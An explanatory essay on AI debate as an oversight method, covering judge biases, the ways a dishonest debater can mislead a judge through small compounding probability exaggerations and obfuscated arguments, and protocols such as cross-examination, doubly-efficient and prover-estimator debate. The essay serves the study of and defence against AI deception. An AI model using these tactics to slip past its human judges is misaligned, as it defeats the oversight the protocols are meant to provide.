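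Bob has good reason to bring up the base rate, but the judge also has to use it properly. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that people may do better with frequencies. Bob could say that out of 100 such drugs, 10 succeed and 90 fail, and that 7 of the successes and 18 of the failures pass the early trial. So 7 of the 25 drugs that pass will succeed. Alice can use frequencies too, and may choose a misleading group of drugs to count. The paper proposes experiments to test, among other things, whether debates on statistical questions make it too easy to lie with statistics. It considers using simple gambles, because psychologists have already documented people's biases about them, but notes that an honest debater could often settle a question about a simple gamble with one calculation.

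Another mistake is the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate a detailed story as more probable than one of its parts. "The trial will succeed because the drug reduces inflammation" can't be more probable than "the trial will succeed". If the chance of success is 0.7 and reduced inflammation would be the reason in 60% of successes, the detailed version has a probability of 0.42. A debater rewarded for raising the judge's probability might add such details because they make success easier to imagine.

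Dilution is the mistake most relevant to Alice's eight facts. *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* reports that adding weak or irrelevant evidence to very strong evidence tends to lower people's belief, and that researchers have replicated this in many studies, including studies of legal reasoning. It suggests that people average evidence when they should add it. From even odds, a fact with a ratio of 10 justifies a probability of 0.91, and a fact with a ratio of 1.5 justifies 0.6. Together they justify 0.94, but a judge who averages the two probabilities will say about 0.76. Such a judge would be at 0.67 after hearing one of Alice's eight facts and still at 0.67 after hearing all of them.

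Adding weak arguments to a strong one can dilute its effect or strengthen it, depending on the arguments. In *The paradox of argument strength*, Obermaier and Koch (2024) showed people a politician's case for renovating a cultural center. Support on a five-point scale averaged 3.88 among those who read one strong argument and 4.22 among those who also read three weak ones, a gain of a little under half a standard deviation. When they repeated the experiment with a railway project, the weak arguments lowered support from 3.75 to 3.47, or by about a third of a standard deviation. Each group had only 50 to 60 people.

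Obermaier and Koch suspected that the "weak" arguments for the cultural center had not been weak enough, since readers rated them only 0.78 points below the strong one, compared with 1.31 points for the railway. They later compared adding weak arguments with adding moderately strong ones, in an advertisement for a health check-up, and concluded that moderate arguments strengthen a case while weak ones dilute it. Their participants rated how good an idea was and didn't give probabilities, so the results may not carry over exactly to a judge's credence. If they do, Bob could weaken Alice's case by volunteering feeble arguments for it.

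*Improving judgment accuracy by sequential adjustment* reports a related problem when people estimate quantities, such as the price of a diamond. They underuse a highly informative cue when they see it next to cues that are barely informative or uninformative.

Weak evidence for a claim can also make people think the claim is less likely. *Perceiving Speaker's Certainty* describes an experiment in which people who read weak evidence that a public policy would work thought success was less likely than people who read no evidence did. People considered the same evidence supportive when they judged it separately.

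This isn't always a mistake. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) tested it with a game that closely resembles Kovařík and Carey's model. Two contestants see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, that the judge can't see. One contestant wants the judge to believe that the average length is above five inches, and the other wants the judge to believe it is below. Each shows the judge one of the five sticks. The 723 participants first said which stick from an example set they expected each contestant to show, and then played the judge.

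In an experiment where contestants argued about the average length of five sticks, about two-thirds of participants expected contestants to show the stick that best supported their side. When these participants saw weak evidence, such as a six-inch stick from the contestant arguing for "longer", their belief in that contestant's side averaged 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. Among the other third, it averaged 50.1. The first group reasoned well, because if six inches is the longest stick and the other four could be any length from one to six, the expected average is only four inches.

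Kovařík and Carey's judge would have missed this, because it treats each fact as if nobody had selected it. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) traces economists' work on more suspicious judges, who draw skeptical inferences from silence, back to 1981. But suspicion can mislead a judge in the drug debate. When Alice opens with a fact whose ratio is only 2, the judge can correctly infer that she has nothing stronger. In the stick game, that would count against her side, because there are only four other sticks. In the drug debate, she may have seven more facts just as good, and a judge who doesn't know this will underrate her case.

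Judges may also react more to the speaker than to the evidence. In an experiment reported in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, testimony from a reliable source raised people's belief in a claim by 1.31 standard deviations, while the same testimony from an unreliable source lowered it. A judge who sees Alice as a hired advocate might therefore become less confident in her claim with each true fact she reveals.

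## Does uncertainty make a dishonest argument harder to expose?

A debate should expose a liar by narrowing the dispute until the liar has to defend something plainly false. In an interview with Filan (2021), Beth Barnes compared this to searching a tree of claims for a flawed one. Barnes and colleagues told their judges to look for evidence of a lie, because they expected this to be much easier than weighing the overall strength of both cases.

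When the honest answer is a probability, there may be no such lie to find. The argument for this worry has five premises:

1. To win, the honest debater has to lead the judge to a step that is clearly wrong.
2. When the honest answer to a question is a probability, the honest answers to many of the steps behind it are probabilities too.
3. A dishonest debater can distort the conclusion by stating many of these probabilities slightly too high, without asserting anything plainly false.
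4. The judge can't tell whether the probability stated for any one step is slightly too high.
5. The outcome doesn't settle the matter, because even an event with a probability of 0.9 fails to happen one time in ten.

If all five premises hold, a debater can badly mislead the judge without making any statement that loses the debate. The last two premises concern only a single step and a single outcome, so this conclusion may not hold if someone can examine many steps or outcomes together.

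### Twenty small exaggerations

Suppose a regulator will accept the drug trial's data only if all twenty of its clinics pass an inspection. Both debaters believe that each clinic has a 0.97 chance of passing, independently of the others, so the honest probability that all of them pass is 0.97²⁰, or about 0.54. Alice tells the judge that each clinic's chance is 0.99, which gives 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. An investor who needs at least a 60% chance would wrongly go ahead.

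Bob can challenge any of Alice's twenty numbers, but the dispute is only between 0.99 and 0.97. To settle it with data, the judge needs the results of past inspections at similar clinics. The pass rate among n such clinics has a standard error of √(0.97 × 0.03 / n), so the judge needs about 290 of them for a gap of 0.02 to equal two standard errors. If the clinic is unusual, such records may not exist.

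The inspections don't settle it either. If a clinic fails, Alice can point out that her estimates implied an 18% chance of at least one failure. Bob's implied 46%, so a failure is about 2.5 times as likely if he is right, which is fairly weak evidence against her. And even if Bob is right, there is a 54% chance that every clinic passes, which would make Alice look like the better forecaster.

Bob may not even gain by challenging her. Under the OpenAI team's later rules, a debater gives up a small part of its score to choose which claim to examine next. Barnes explained to Filan that an honest debater recovers these points by reaching a clear flaw, while a dishonest one keeps losing points and never finds one. But Bob won't reach a clear flaw in this debate. If each debater's score is the difference between their log scores, saying 0.97 against Alice's 0.99 gains him only 0.013 per clinic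 on average. If he must give up more than that to challenge her number, he does better to let it stand.

A judge who can draw unlimited samples can rule out exaggerated probabilities. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyze a protocol in which a debater states a probability for each step of a computation and the judge tests one disputed number by sampling. They find that small biases don't change who wins, but the judge has to test the number very precisely so that errors too small to detect can't add up to a wrong answer. Even if an error in the steps never grows on its way to the conclusion, their formula requires more than 19 million samples. That may be feasible when each sample is a run of a computer program, but not when it is an inspection of a clinic.

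### Flaws that nobody could find

The OpenAI team ran into a related problem in 2019, when Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the flaw.

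She had a good argument of her own in the perpetual motion machine example, but Barnes and colleagues wanted the judge to settle one small claim rather than compare two large arguments.

The general difficulty is called the long computation problem. A dishonest debater claims that a very long calculation supports its answer. The honest debater may know the answer is wrong but can't say where the calculation fails. Under the 2019 rules, an argument counted as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it.

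For example, suppose Bob can prove that some string of 20 zeros and ones has a certain property, but doesn't know which string it is. Alice claims that no string starting with 0 has the property, and that no string starting with 1 has it either. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob has to guess which. If only one string has the property and they continue digit by digit, Bob has about a one in a million chance of guessing every digit correctly.

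Estimates can hide a lie in a similar way. In the team's example, debaters can count exactly only over short stretches. They know only that each of a million items independently has an even chance of meeting some condition, so their best estimate of the total is 500,000, with a standard error of 500. Alice claims 502,000. When Bob asks her to split the total into two halves, she puts half of the extra 2,000 into each, and does the same at every later split.

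| Halvings | Items in the stretch | Alice's exaggeration | Standard error of an honest estimate | Exaggeration in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 4 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 500 | 250 | 2 |
| 4 | 62,500 | 125 | 125 | 1 |
| 10 | 977 | 2 | 16 | 1/8 |

The exaggeration halves at each step, while the standard error falls by only about 30%. After ten halvings, the judge could count all 977 items and find that Alice was off by 16, but an honest debater would typically be off by as much. For the exaggeration to amount to two standard errors, the judge would have to count 256 of the 1,024 stretches, a quarter of all the items.

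Bob's position is therefore strongest before any halving, when the lie is four standard errors wide. But to use this advantage, he has to convince the judge that the standard error is 500, and the judge may have no way to check that.

### Obfuscated arguments

By the end of 2020, the team had concluded that dishonest debaters could often deliberately create what Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call an obfuscated argument. This is a long argument for a false conclusion in which neither debater can find the flawed step, even if both know that one exists.

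The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the conclusion is true, and about 50% likely to be true if the conclusion is false. They assert it, argue that it implies the conclusion, and then defend both the subclaim and the implication in the same way.

They illustrate this with formal logic. Alice wants to defend a false claim F, so she picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true. She then asserts "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second assertion is false, and if A is false, the first one is. She can split each assertion into two more so that exactly one of the four is false, and so on. After ten rounds, she has 1,024 assertions, exactly one of them false. Bob knows that F is false, but his credence in each assertion is 99.9%. If the judge checks one at random, it will almost certainly be true.

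Barnes and Christiano see no obvious way for a judge to tell such arguments from honest ones. In both cases, the judge sees a long, complicated argument in which one debater says a flaw is too unlikely to worry about and the other says there is probably one somewhere. When they wrote out part of an honest argument about a physics problem, they had around 30 claims with less than half of it expanded. Among the claims at the bottom, the debaters' largest disagreement was between about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

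*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes the difficulty in terms of computing time. Alice breaks a problem into subproblems and answers them all, getting exactly one wrong. Since neither debater knows which one, Bob has to check every answer, and the debate no longer saves any work.

The evidence that debaters can do this in practice is thin. Barnes told Filan her team hadn't robustly shown it by experiment. They had written a number of such arguments and judged by eye that the method seemed to work. She was pessimistic anyway, and thought the problem made debate significantly less powerful than the team had hoped.

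### Unknown flaws and uncertain answers

A judge may not be able to tell an obfuscated argument from Alice's case about the clinics, since both consist of many claims that each seem nearly certain. But in the logic example, Bob is certain that the conclusion is false. His 99.9% only reflects that he doesn't know where the flaw is, and enough checking would find it. In the clinic example, Bob is unsure of the conclusion. There is no false step to find, and more computing power wouldn't tell him which clinics will pass.

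The probabilities also combine differently. Bob can multiply his probabilities for the clinics because the inspections are independent. If he multiplied his credences in the 1,024 assertions, he would get 0.37, even though he knows they can't all be true. Barnes and Christiano deal with this by having debaters state the probability of each claim assuming the earlier ones are true. Bob then gives 0.999 for the first assertion, 0.5 for the second-to-last and 0 for the last, so the product is correctly 0.

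This makes Bob's numbers consistent, but it doesn't help him find the flaw. If the judge checks only the last assertion, which Bob gave a probability of 0, it will be true 1,023 times out of 1,024. Bob will then look as if he lost, although he gave the right probability.

Honest debaters often can't defend their numbers either. In the clinic example, Bob may believe 0.97 because a rule of thumb worked well throughout his training. Barnes told Filan that a debater would have to defend such a rule by saying how well it worked on each half of the training data and inviting the opponent to challenge either figure. But an efficient model won't have kept those records, so Bob's honest 0.97 may be as hard to defend as Alice's 0.99.

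### Keeping score over many debates

Alice can explain away one failed inspection more easily than a long series of them. Suppose that in trial after trial, each with twenty clinics, she gives a probability of 0.82 to events that happen 54% of the time. After about 14 trials, the gap between her probability and the observed frequency exceeds two standard errors. Detecting the exaggeration by pooling individual inspections takes about as long, because it requires about 300 inspections, or 15 trials.

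A proper scoring rule gives debaters a reason to be honest. Barnes and Christiano adopted one so that debaters wouldn't exaggerate to win more often. Suppose one debater says 99.99% and the other gives the honest answer of 98%. If each debater's result is their own log score minus the other's, the exaggerator gains 0.02 when the claim is true and loses 5.3 when it is false, for an average loss of about 0.09.

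The developer's choice of which claims to score also matters. Under the Brier score, Alice's exaggeration adds an average penalty of only 0.0004 per clinic, or 0.008 for all twenty, but it adds 0.075 on the conclusion, so scoring only the claims about individual clinics would hardly discourage her.

This reply works only if someone learns the outcomes, the questions are fairly independent and Alice exaggerates habitually. If she exaggerates in only one trial in ten, the average gap shrinks to less than 0.03, and it takes about 1,300 trials for the gap to reach two standard errors. She could also save her exaggerations for questions whose outcomes nobody will learn.

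There are two ways to catch Alice without waiting for outcomes. Holland and colleagues add a sliding-window check for discrepancies that persist over many rounds of the same debate. It limits how much bias a debater can keep up without losing, but makes more work for the judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that Bob challenge Alice to solve related subproblems whose answers he has secretly planted. In the clinic example, he could include some clinics that inspectors have already visited, as long as Alice can't recognize them. The post describes cases where this approach works and others where it fails.

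Scoring hurts honest debaters much less than dishonest ones. A well-calibrated debater will look overconfident by two standard errors only about 2% of the time. But scoring can't distinguish a liar from a debater who sincerely believes 0.99 and is wrong.

### Checking that the numbers fit together

Even without knowing any outcomes, Bob can check Alice's numbers against the laws of probability. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.75 that the regulator will accept the data and later, while arguing about something else, gives 0.35 that it will reject them. The two should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.10. If she bet at those odds, she would pay $1.10 for a pair of tickets that returns $1 whatever the regulator decides. A judge who knows nothing about drugs or regulators can see that her numbers are inconsistent.

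The same laws limit what Alice can claim about the clinics. If each of the twenty clinics has a 0.99 chance of passing, the chance that at least one fails can't exceed 20 × 0.01, or 0.20. The chance that all of them pass must therefore lie between 0.80 and 0.99, even if the inspections aren't independent. If Alice claimed 0.995, Bob could prove that she was contradicting herself.

However, Alice's numbers can easily be consistent but wrong. Saying 0.99 for each clinic and 0.82 for all of them together breaks no law of probability. The check catches her only if she states several related numbers that conflict, so she is safer stating few.

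Honest debaters also make small slips. Even the fairly consistent ratings in *Pander Score* were off by 0.029 on average, which is more than the 0.02 that Alice adds for each clinic. A judge that punishes every discrepancy of that size will often punish honest debaters, especially those who state a lot of numbers, but one that ignores small discrepancies will miss a liar who keeps each one small.

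### Cross-examination

A debater can also avoid contradictions by staying vague. Barnes and colleagues saw this in a debate about a floating iceberg with an air bubble inside. In one part of the argument, the dishonest debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the air, and in another, only the ice. Whichever part the honest debater attacked, the dishonest debater could choose the meaning that made that part true.

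Their solution was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the developer saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy and quote its answers to the judge. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. If it always gives the same answer, the opponent attacks the part of the argument that this answer makes false. If its answers vary, the opponent can ask several times and show the judge the contradiction.

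This works for probabilities too. Suppose Alice says each clinic is "very likely" to pass. If Bob disputes this, she can say she meant 0.9. If he disputes the conclusion that all twenty will pass, she needs 0.99, because with 0.9 the chance of that is only 0.12. A saved copy of Alice has to give a number without information about which of the two Bob will dispute.

Cross-examination requires that a developer can copy the debaters and that Bob can predict what the copies will answer. Barnes and colleagues assume he can, because both debaters are copies of the same model. They also worry that training could be unstable, because each debater benefits from coordinating with its own copies while staying unpredictable to an identical opponent.

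Even when it works, cross-examination only forces Alice to commit to a number, and she passes if she says 0.99 every time. An honest debater could do worse, because the 2019 rules let the opponent ask the same question about ten times and choose which answers to show. If her answers vary between 0.95 and 0.99, a dishonest opponent can present the two extremes as a contradiction, since they imply probabilities of 0.36 and 0.82 for the twenty clinics. Showing the judge all the answers would largely solve this.

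### Carrying doubt up to the conclusion

The judge could also guard against a dishonest argument by being less confident in its conclusions. In the discussion under abramdemski's post, Christiano says that a judge will be very uncertain at the bottom of a short debate, and that this uncertainty will "propagate all the way up". A judge who can't tell whether each clinic's chance is 0.97 or 0.99 should conclude that the chance for all twenty could be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.82, rather than accept 0.82.

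To do this well, the judge has to consider that the errors may all point the same way. If twenty honest estimates were each off by about 0.02 in random directions, the errors would mostly cancel, and the conclusion would typically be off by only about 0.05. Alice's errors are all in her favor, so they shift the conclusion by 0.27. A judge who assumed the errors were random would be far too confident in Alice's conclusion.

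This caution also hurts honest debaters. If every clinic really had a 0.99 chance, 0.82 would be the right answer, and the judge still wouldn't accept it. The problem gets worse as the argument gets longer. With a hundred clinics, the same doubt about each one leaves the judge with a range from 0.05 to 0.37. A debater who benefits from the judge's ignorance could therefore gain by lengthening the argument. Barnes told Filan that her team worried as much about a dishonest debater forcing a draw as about one winning, because debates that always end in draws are useless.

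A stricter approach is to reject arguments that small errors could overturn. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is this fragile. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it. If Alice says that 50 do, a single mistake could overturn her conclusion, and Bob wins by pointing this out. If she says that 66 do, her conclusion is false only if she is wrong about at least 17 of them, in which case Bob has a good chance of finding a mistake by checking a few at random. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes another remedy that also needs stable arguments. Rules like these would stop Alice from resting her case on twenty clinics that all have to pass, but they would also stop an honest debater from doing so, even though the regulator requires all twenty.

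## Can a debate check a probability piece by piece?

The debaters' probability of 0.7 for the drug trial depends on many smaller judgements, and a judge has time to check only a few. For ordinary facts, debaters in the 2018 game narrow a disputed conclusion to a single small step for the judge to check. Irving and colleagues left open how to do this when the steps involve chance.

### When each step involves chance

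Their method works for a long simulation in which every step follows from the one before. The debaters keep halving the disputed stretch, as they did with disputed sums, until they disagree about only one step, and the judge checks that step.

Now suppose Alice is supposed to simulate a trial with 20 patients, each of whom has a 50% chance of recovering, but she chooses each outcome herself instead of drawing it at random, and reports that all 20 recovered. Whichever patient Bob asks about, recovery had a 50% chance, so the judge finds nothing wrong. But an honest simulation would give this result only about once in a million runs.

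Irving and colleagues considered three replies:

- Bob could point to a total that looks wrong, such as 20 recoveries when about ten would be normal. They doubt that every misleading simulation has such a total.
- Bob could show another simulation whose steps are just as plausible and whose result is the opposite. But a dishonest Bob could do the same to discredit a typical run.
- The developer could fix all the random numbers in advance, so that only one result is correct. An honest debater would then have to reproduce that exact run, which they think practical systems probably couldn't learn to do.

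Averages cause a milder problem. Debaters can check an average by the same halving, but this takes many rounds, and they need to know the average of every group they discuss.

### Tossing the coins together

In doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues stop Alice from choosing the luck. They also treat human judgement as random, because the answer to a question such as "Does this study have a clear flaw?" depends on who gives it. The debaters follow a fixed list of instructions, and each step works as follows:

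1. Alice states the probability that the answer to this step is "yes", given the earlier answers.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without knowing the other's.
3. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.3.
4. If the result is no higher than Alice's probability, the answer is "yes". Otherwise it is "no".
5. Bob either accepts the step or stops the debate to challenge Alice's probability.

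If one debater picks its number evenly at random, the result is evenly random too, whatever the other picks. The debaters get the numbers from separate copies of each other, as in cross-examination, so neither can adjust its number to suit the other's. In a version of the proof that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked by computer, the random numbers come from outside the debate. Either way, Alice can no longer declare that all 20 patients recovered, because she has to give each patient a probability and accept the results of the tosses.

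If Bob challenges a probability, the judge puts the question to many randomly chosen people. Alice wins if the share who answer "yes" is close enough to her number, and Bob wins if it isn't. If Bob never challenges, the answer to the last step decides the debate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. One instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice says that three-quarters of people would find such a flaw in a particular study. If Bob objects, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if about three-quarters of them agree that the study is flawed.

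Alice's number here is a share of raters, not a credence that the study is flawed. Three-quarters of raters might miss a flaw that is undeniable to anyone who reads the appendix. The drug trial involves both randomness in the world and a judge's lack of knowledge, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest future work could distinguish.

### How many people the judge has to ask

The number of human judgements depends on how much small errors in the steps can change the result, not on how many steps the instructions have. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number K. If every step's probability is off by at most e, the probability of the final "yes" is off by less than K × e.

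They compare two questions about a survey with 1,000 yes-or-no answers, where each answer has a 0.1% chance of being flipped. The errors barely change the average, but leave only a 57% chance of correctly telling whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even. They consider it almost meaningless to ask a question this sensitive.

If errors can grow K times larger on their way to the result, the judge has to measure each probability K times more precisely. That takes a number of human judgements proportional to K², because precision improves only with the square root of the number of people. With K = 1, the constants in the proof require about 20 million judgements, much as in the formula of Holland and colleagues. Telling 0.75 from 0.70 with reasonable confidence takes only about 300, but errors smaller than that difference could then add up.

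The guarantee applies when the instructions lead to "yes" more than two-thirds of the time or less than one-third of the time. Alice can win at least 60% of debates if she is right to claim "yes", but Bob can limit her to at most 40% if she is wrong. The developer repeats the debate and takes a majority vote.

For the drug question, the majority vote would discard the most useful information. If the instructions lead to "yes" 70% of the time, the bounds in the proof imply that Alice wins between about 67% and 74% of debates when both sides play well. Her win rate is therefore a fairly good estimate of how often the instructions lead to "yes", which is the drug's chance of success only if the instructions describe the trial well. The verdicts are like the noisy ones that Irving and colleagues suggested, except that neither debater controls the noise.

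Doubly-efficient debate also requires Bob to say which step is wrong. He can do that if the argument is short enough to write out and check in full, but not if Alice presents an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither debater can find.

### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate, a protocol from 2025, gives the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question and breaks her case into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how probable each piece is. The debate proceeds as follows:

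1. Alice answers "yes" or "no", and Bob states his probability of "yes".
2. A random draw turns Bob's probability into a "yes" or a "no", and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
3. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and lists subclaims that would settle the question.
4. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim in turn. A random draw makes each one true or false before he moves on to the next, so he can take the earlier draws into account.
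5. A fixed rule, such as "at least two of the three must be true", combines the draws into an answer. Alice gains if this answer differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
6. Alice picks one subclaim. Bob's probability for it is now in dispute, and the debate returns to step 3.
7. Once the disputed claim is small enough, the judge decides whether it is true, and this decision replaces the random draws.

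Let p be Bob's disputed probability, and let m be 1 if the combined answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". Let s be 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". With k rounds left before the judge's decision, Alice earns

rᵏ × s × (m − p),

and Bob loses the same amount. The number r is at most ¼, so the stakes at least quadruple every round. If there are d rounds of subclaims, the opening reward in step 2 is rᵈ⁺¹.

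Each round resembles the earlier game of naming a price. Here Bob sets the price of a claim, and Alice bets that it is too low or too high. Only the last bet depends on the judge. In earlier rounds, Bob's own probabilities for the subclaims settle the bet, so he loses money if his numbers are inconsistent.

### An example with two levels

Suppose the question is whether a drug beat the placebo in an early trial at three hospitals. The answer counts as "yes" if the drug did better at two or more hospitals. Each hospital treated three groups of patients, and the drug counts as doing better at a hospital if it did better in at least two of that hospital's groups. The judge has time to check the records of only one group. The drug did better in all nine groups, and both debaters know this.

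If r = ¼ and we scale the payoffs so that the opening reward is 1 point, the stakes are 4 points for the round about hospitals, 16 for the round about patient groups and 64 for the judge's check. Alice truthfully answers "yes". If Bob also tells the truth, he gives a probability of 1 every time, and Alice earns only the opening point.

Bob could try to save part of that point by saying 0.4. Alice then expects only 0.4 points from the opening, and replies that his number is too low. Bob now has three options:

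- He can tell the truth about the hospitals. His own numbers then imply that the answer is certainly "yes", which contradicts his 0.4, and Alice gains 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 points.
- He can give each hospital a probability of 0.43, which makes the chance that at least two are true about 0.4. His numbers now fit together, but Alice picks a hospital and says that 0.43 is too low. If he tells the truth about its patient groups, she gains 16 × 0.57 = 9.1 points.
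- He can go on lying and give each patient group a probability of 0.45. The judge then checks one group and finds that the drug did better, and Alice gains 64 × 0.55 = 35.2 points.

| Bob's strategy | Opening | Hospitals | Patient groups | Judge | Alice's average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always truthful | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Lies about the answer only | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
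| Also lies about the hospitals | 0.4 | 0.0 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 9.5 |
| Lies to the end | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 35.2 | 35.5 |

Since Bob loses whatever Alice gains, he does best by telling the truth. He can delay being caught in a lie, but each delay increases his penalty.

### Why Bob doesn't have to find the flaw

Suppose Alice claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that the claim is false, but nobody knows a fast way to find the number's factors. Alice divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into four ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. One of these four subclaims is false, and neither debater knows which.

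Under the older rules, Bob would have to guess the range, then guess again each time Alice divided it further, and he would almost certainly lose.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob can say that the number is certainly not prime and that each range has a 0.75 probability of containing no factor. He takes the earlier draws into account so that exactly one subclaim always comes out false. The combined answer is therefore always "not prime", as he first said. If Alice bets that 0.75 is too low for one of the ranges, she will be right about the range three times in four. She gains 0.25 of the stake when she is right and loses 0.75 when she is wrong, so on average she gains nothing. She also earned nothing for her false opening answer, but would have earned the opening point by answering "not prime".

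Bob can therefore express uncertainty about where the flaw is without conceding the argument. His probabilities only have to be good enough that Alice can't gain by betting against them. This is a demanding kind of calibration. Even if 75% of all the claims he rates at 0.75 are true, Alice could gain if she recognized a group of them that were true 90% of the time, because she would pick those and say "too low". The proof requires that, on average over the questions, no test Alice can run distinguishes the correct answers from random draws based on Bob's probabilities.

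### What the theorems promise

Two theorems turn this into a guarantee. Let V be Alice's total payoff and n the length of the question in bits. The theorems set the number of rounds so that the opening reward is 1/n.

The first theorem covers an honest Alice. If she can correctly answer every subclaim and her argument is stable, a condition explained below, then whatever Bob does,

average V ≥ (1 − ε)/n,

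where ε is a small number from the stability condition. This holds for nearly all questions if the two conditions do.

The second theorem covers every possible Alice. For any strategy she uses, Bob has a reply that gives

average V ≤ P(Alice's answer is right)/n + η.

Bob can make η as small as he likes by using more computing power. If Alice earns at least (1 − ε)/n on average, the second theorem implies that her answers are right with probability at least 1 − ε − nη. If ε and nη are both 0.01, this lower bound is 98%. So a developer can check whether training worked from Alice's average payoff, as long as Bob is playing well.

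A third result describes where training should end up. Suppose Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds his best reply (a Stackelberg game). If the conditions of the first theorem hold for nearly every question, Alice is right more than 1 − 4ε of the time in any approximate equilibrium of this game. The protocol's designers therefore recommend giving Bob several training updates for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her.

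Bob's reply can take a lot of computation. The bound on that computation includes a factor of 2²𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for three subclaims and more than a trillion for twenty. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but it doesn't explain how to train him or guarantee that training will find him. It constructs his probabilities by starting with an even spread and correcting them whenever Alice could tell them from the truth. Each correction uses the correct answers, which no developer has.

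Alice's payoff is also noisy. In the hospital example, an honest opening is worth 1 point, but the judge's check is worth up to 64. When Bob is unsure of the last claim, luck in the final round can easily hide the value of a correct answer, so the developer has to average over many debates to see it.

### Stability

The first theorem requires Alice's argument to be stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. Suppose each of Bob's probabilities is within ε of the correct value, which is 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one. The argument is stable if these errors change the probability of the combined answer by less than ρε, and the theorem uses ρ = ½.

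The hospital argument is well within the 1% error limit. If all three subclaims are true and Bob gives each a probability of 0.98, his ε is 0.02 and the combined answer is wrong only 0.1% of the time. The error is far above the limit for the regulator who requires all twenty clinics to pass inspection. If every clinic will pass and Bob gives each a 0.98 chance, the combined answer is wrong 33% of the time.

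Bob can defeat an unstable argument, even a sound one, by rating every step slightly too low. Suppose a conclusion needs all of 100 steps, every step is correct, and the judge can check any one of them. There is only one round of subclaims, so the opening is worth 1 point and the judge's check is worth 16. Bob says that the conclusion is certainly false and that each step is 99% likely to be correct, with exactly one step false in every draw. These claims are consistent. Alice can pick any step and show that it is correct, but this earns her only 16 × 0.01 = 0.16 points, less than the 1 point she would have earned if Bob had told the truth.

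He couldn't do this if the conclusion needed only a majority of 99 steps to be true. To deny the conclusion, he would have to make at least 50 steps false in every draw. His probability for at least one step would then be off by 0.5 or more, and Alice would earn at least 8 points by picking that step.

A developer could make the 100-step argument work by attaching more than 100 times as much reward to the judge's check as to the opening. With several rounds, however, the reward would have to rise about a hundredfold each time. After three rounds, the opening reward would be roughly a millionth of the final one and would have almost no effect on training.

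If an argument is unstable, an honest Alice may earn too little for anyone to trust her answer. Instability doesn't cause the protocol to reward false answers, because the second theorem doesn't require stability. The protocol's designers compare stability to a check scientists use when combining many studies, dropping one at a time to see whether the conclusion changes. They prove that an argument with enough independent evidence behind each basic claim can be made stable, though the evidence needed grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

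Mathematical proofs are an exception, since one wrong step can invalidate them. The designers suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts and using prover-estimator debate for the rest. This may not be enough for a case like the twenty clinics, where the regulator's rule means that one error can also make the answer to an ordinary factual question wrong.

### When the honest answer stays at 0.7

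The theorems assume that each question has a right answer and that an honest Alice can know it. In the hospital example, when Bob expresses doubt, he is either lying or unable to find something out. In the drug trial, both debaters honestly believe that the chance of success is 0.7, and they couldn't work out the result with any amount of computing power.

Alice's answer is of little use in this case because she would say "yes" whether Bob says 0.51, 0.7 or 0.99. At 0.7, for example, she earns 0.7 points on average for "yes" and 0.3 for "no". A win-or-lose debate would give the same verdict.

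Bob's opening probability is more informative, and he can have good reason to report it honestly. In the simplest version of the game, there are no subclaims, and the developer waits for the trial's result and uses it in place of the judge's decision. The opening is worth 1 point and the final check 4. Suppose Bob's credence is 0.7. If he says 0.7, he loses 0.7 points to Alice on average. If he says 0.5 to reduce the opening reward, Alice bets that he is too low, and he loses 0.5 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.3 on average. If he says 0.9, he loses 0.9 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.7. He therefore does best by stating his credence, and a developer who wants a probability should read Bob's number and ignore Alice's answer.

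This version has the same weakness as naming a price. If Alice already knew the result, Bob would do best to say 1, so his incentive to report 0.7 depends on the two debaters knowing roughly the same things.

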